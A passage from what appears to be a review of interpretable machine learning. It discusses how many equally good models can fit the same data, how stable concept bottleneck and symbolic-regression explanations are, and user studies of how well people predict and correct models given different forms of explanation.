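More generally, $ac_1 + bc_2 + Ic_1c_2$ fits whenever $a + b + I = 1$, so the interaction $I$ could be any number, positive or negative. Preferring short formulas would favour $c_1$ or $c_2$ but give no reason to choose between them. To settle the question, we would need data on birds with one trait but not the other.

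This is an extreme case of what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. Madsen and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary model from a set of equally good ones. Steerling-8B's labelled concepts are fixed before training, so explanations from different training runs at least use the same terms, although the concepts' contributions can still differ.

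Retraining a model with different random seeds is the usual test of stability, but it can miss many alternatives. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that models trained this way often rely on similar representations, and instead trains concept bottleneck models to solve the same task with different concepts. If ten ordinary training runs all produce the rule "red belly", this may only mean that the algorithm picks the same one of several equally good rules each time.

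Even after a symbolic regression search is finished, the resulting equation can depend on the rule used to choose it. *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman Alpha Forest Emulator* (2026) fits equations to a model used in astronomy. For eight of eleven parameters, the most accurate equation differed from the simplest one with an error within 10% of the minimum. The search was also not fully reproducible, even with the same random seed.

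However, equations that look different can give the same explanation. In *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library* (2024), two runs on a known physics equation gave different expressions that both simplified to the true one. Additive models that include pairs of concepts have a similar ambiguity, because a pair's surface can absorb part of a single concept's curve. Zhang and colleagues describe the usual solution, which requires each pair's surface to average to zero along each of its inputs. It is therefore fairer to compare explanations after simplifying the equations and applying the same convention to all the curves.

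Stable equations are possible when the data are informative enough. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) repeated its search 25 times on a lung cancer dataset with known equations. The four most frequent terms each appeared in 84% to 100% of the runs, and all four belonged to the true equations. The runs differed mostly in how they approximated the tumour growth curve.

When the data do not favor one explanation, it is more honest to show several. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) presents a way for users to explore many sets of curves that fit about equally well and choose those that agree with their knowledge. The paper acknowledges that there can be so many selections of inputs that it is unclear how a person could make sense of them.

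### What happens when people use them

The largest relevant study of CBMs is by Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* They asked 363 people to classify emails as fraudulent or legitimate, and 342 others to decide which of two species of sparrow a photograph showed. Each CBM had six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows, and a linear read-out. Each participant judged ten items, of which the model classified eight correctly, and received one of four kinds of support at random:

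| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

With emails, people did significantly better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, but the three did not differ significantly from one another. With sparrows, only the two groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unsupported group, and neither was significantly better than the group that saw just the model's answer. The model alone was right 80% of the time, and people who saw concepts beat it by only two or three percentage points.

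The concepts helped some people notice mistakes. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw its concepts but could not change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. People who could change sparrow concepts changed 33% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on sparrows to 86%, compared with 79% for the model's answer alone, a difference that was barely statistically significant. The people who remained had selected themselves and may have been more motivated, although Bogani and colleagues note that the same exclusion made no difference with emails. The evidence that concepts are better than a bare answer is therefore promising but weak. Since both CBMs had linear read-outs, the study does not show whether people would do better or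 worse with a non-linear one.

Other experiments test whether people can predict a model's output. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave people small models with two to five numerical inputs. Participants worked out the output for one input and then for a slightly changed version. These are the shares of 930 people who answered correctly:

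| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% for each question and 25% for both. The tree did best although it is non-linear, so a non-linear model is not necessarily harder to follow than a weighted sum. Part of its advantage was that participants only had to compare numbers, while logistic regression required multiplication and an exponential. Slack and colleagues also counted the operations needed for each answer, much like the steps in the earlier table. Participants took longer as the count rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees.

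Even a weighted sum can be hard to use if people care about the probability and not the logit, because the conversion between them is curved. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué et al., 2024) replaces the S-shaped conversion of logistic models with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1. Between those limits, each weight corresponds to a fixed change in the probability. In a study, 36 AI researchers and practitioners saw the weights of small models of both kinds and predicted how a change in one input would affect the output. They could usually predict the direction of the change for either kind. They mostly failed to predict its size with the logistic models and mostly succeeded with the straight-line ones, where success rates were 23 to 50 percentage points higher.

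The layout of an explanation matters as well as its form. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) reviews a credit-scoring experiment in which people answered faster, more accurately and more confidently with decision tables than with binary trees or written rules, although all three can express the same logic.

People who can predict a model's output don't necessarily make better decisions with it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments with 3,800 people, who could best predict the model's output when it had few inputs and they could see its workings. But seeing the workings made them worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

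No controlled study seems to compare weights, curves, trees and equations over learned concepts. *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (2023) outlines a user study of linear, polynomial, logistic and tree models, which would cover some of these forms. A direct test would give people the same concepts and equally accurate read-outs in different forms, then ask them to predict how correcting a concept would change the output.

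### Is a simpler but less accurate explanation better?

Dervovic and colleagues argue that a small loss of accuracy can be worth accepting for an explanation that people understand correctly. Replacing the S-shaped curve in their additive models lowered AUC by at most 0.003 on average. It harmed the probabilities more, because any risk below about 7% became 0 and any risk above about 93% became 1. On one set of loan data, this happened to about 80% of predictions.

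The argument is strongest when the simpler model makes the decisions, because people then get a true account of a slightly worse model. If the simple formula only approximates a complicated network that makes the decisions, their account is sometimes false. For example, the formulas extracted from the entropy-based network for intensive care disagreed with the network on about one patient in five. Simplicity also may not make an explanation more convincing. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* cites an experiment with 390 people that cast doubt on whether the simplicity of a set of rules determines how readily people accept it.

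*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) rejects the supposed trade-off for most tabular data with noisy outcomes. It finds that very sparse models perform about as well as black boxes on such data. If many different models fit the data, a simple one is probably among them. Concept scores are also tabular data, and some results for read-outs support the argument. With all 85 concepts on AwA2, a linear expert was as accurate as a neural one. But the argument is weaker when an exact rule determines the output, as in COCOLogic, where a linear read-out scored 11 points below a neural network.

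The average loss from simplifying can also be small even when the loss is large on the cases that matter, such as the photographs in COCOLogic-V2 that narrowly fail a rule. People are most likely to need the explanation for these near misses, so the loss should be measured on them as well as on the whole dataset.
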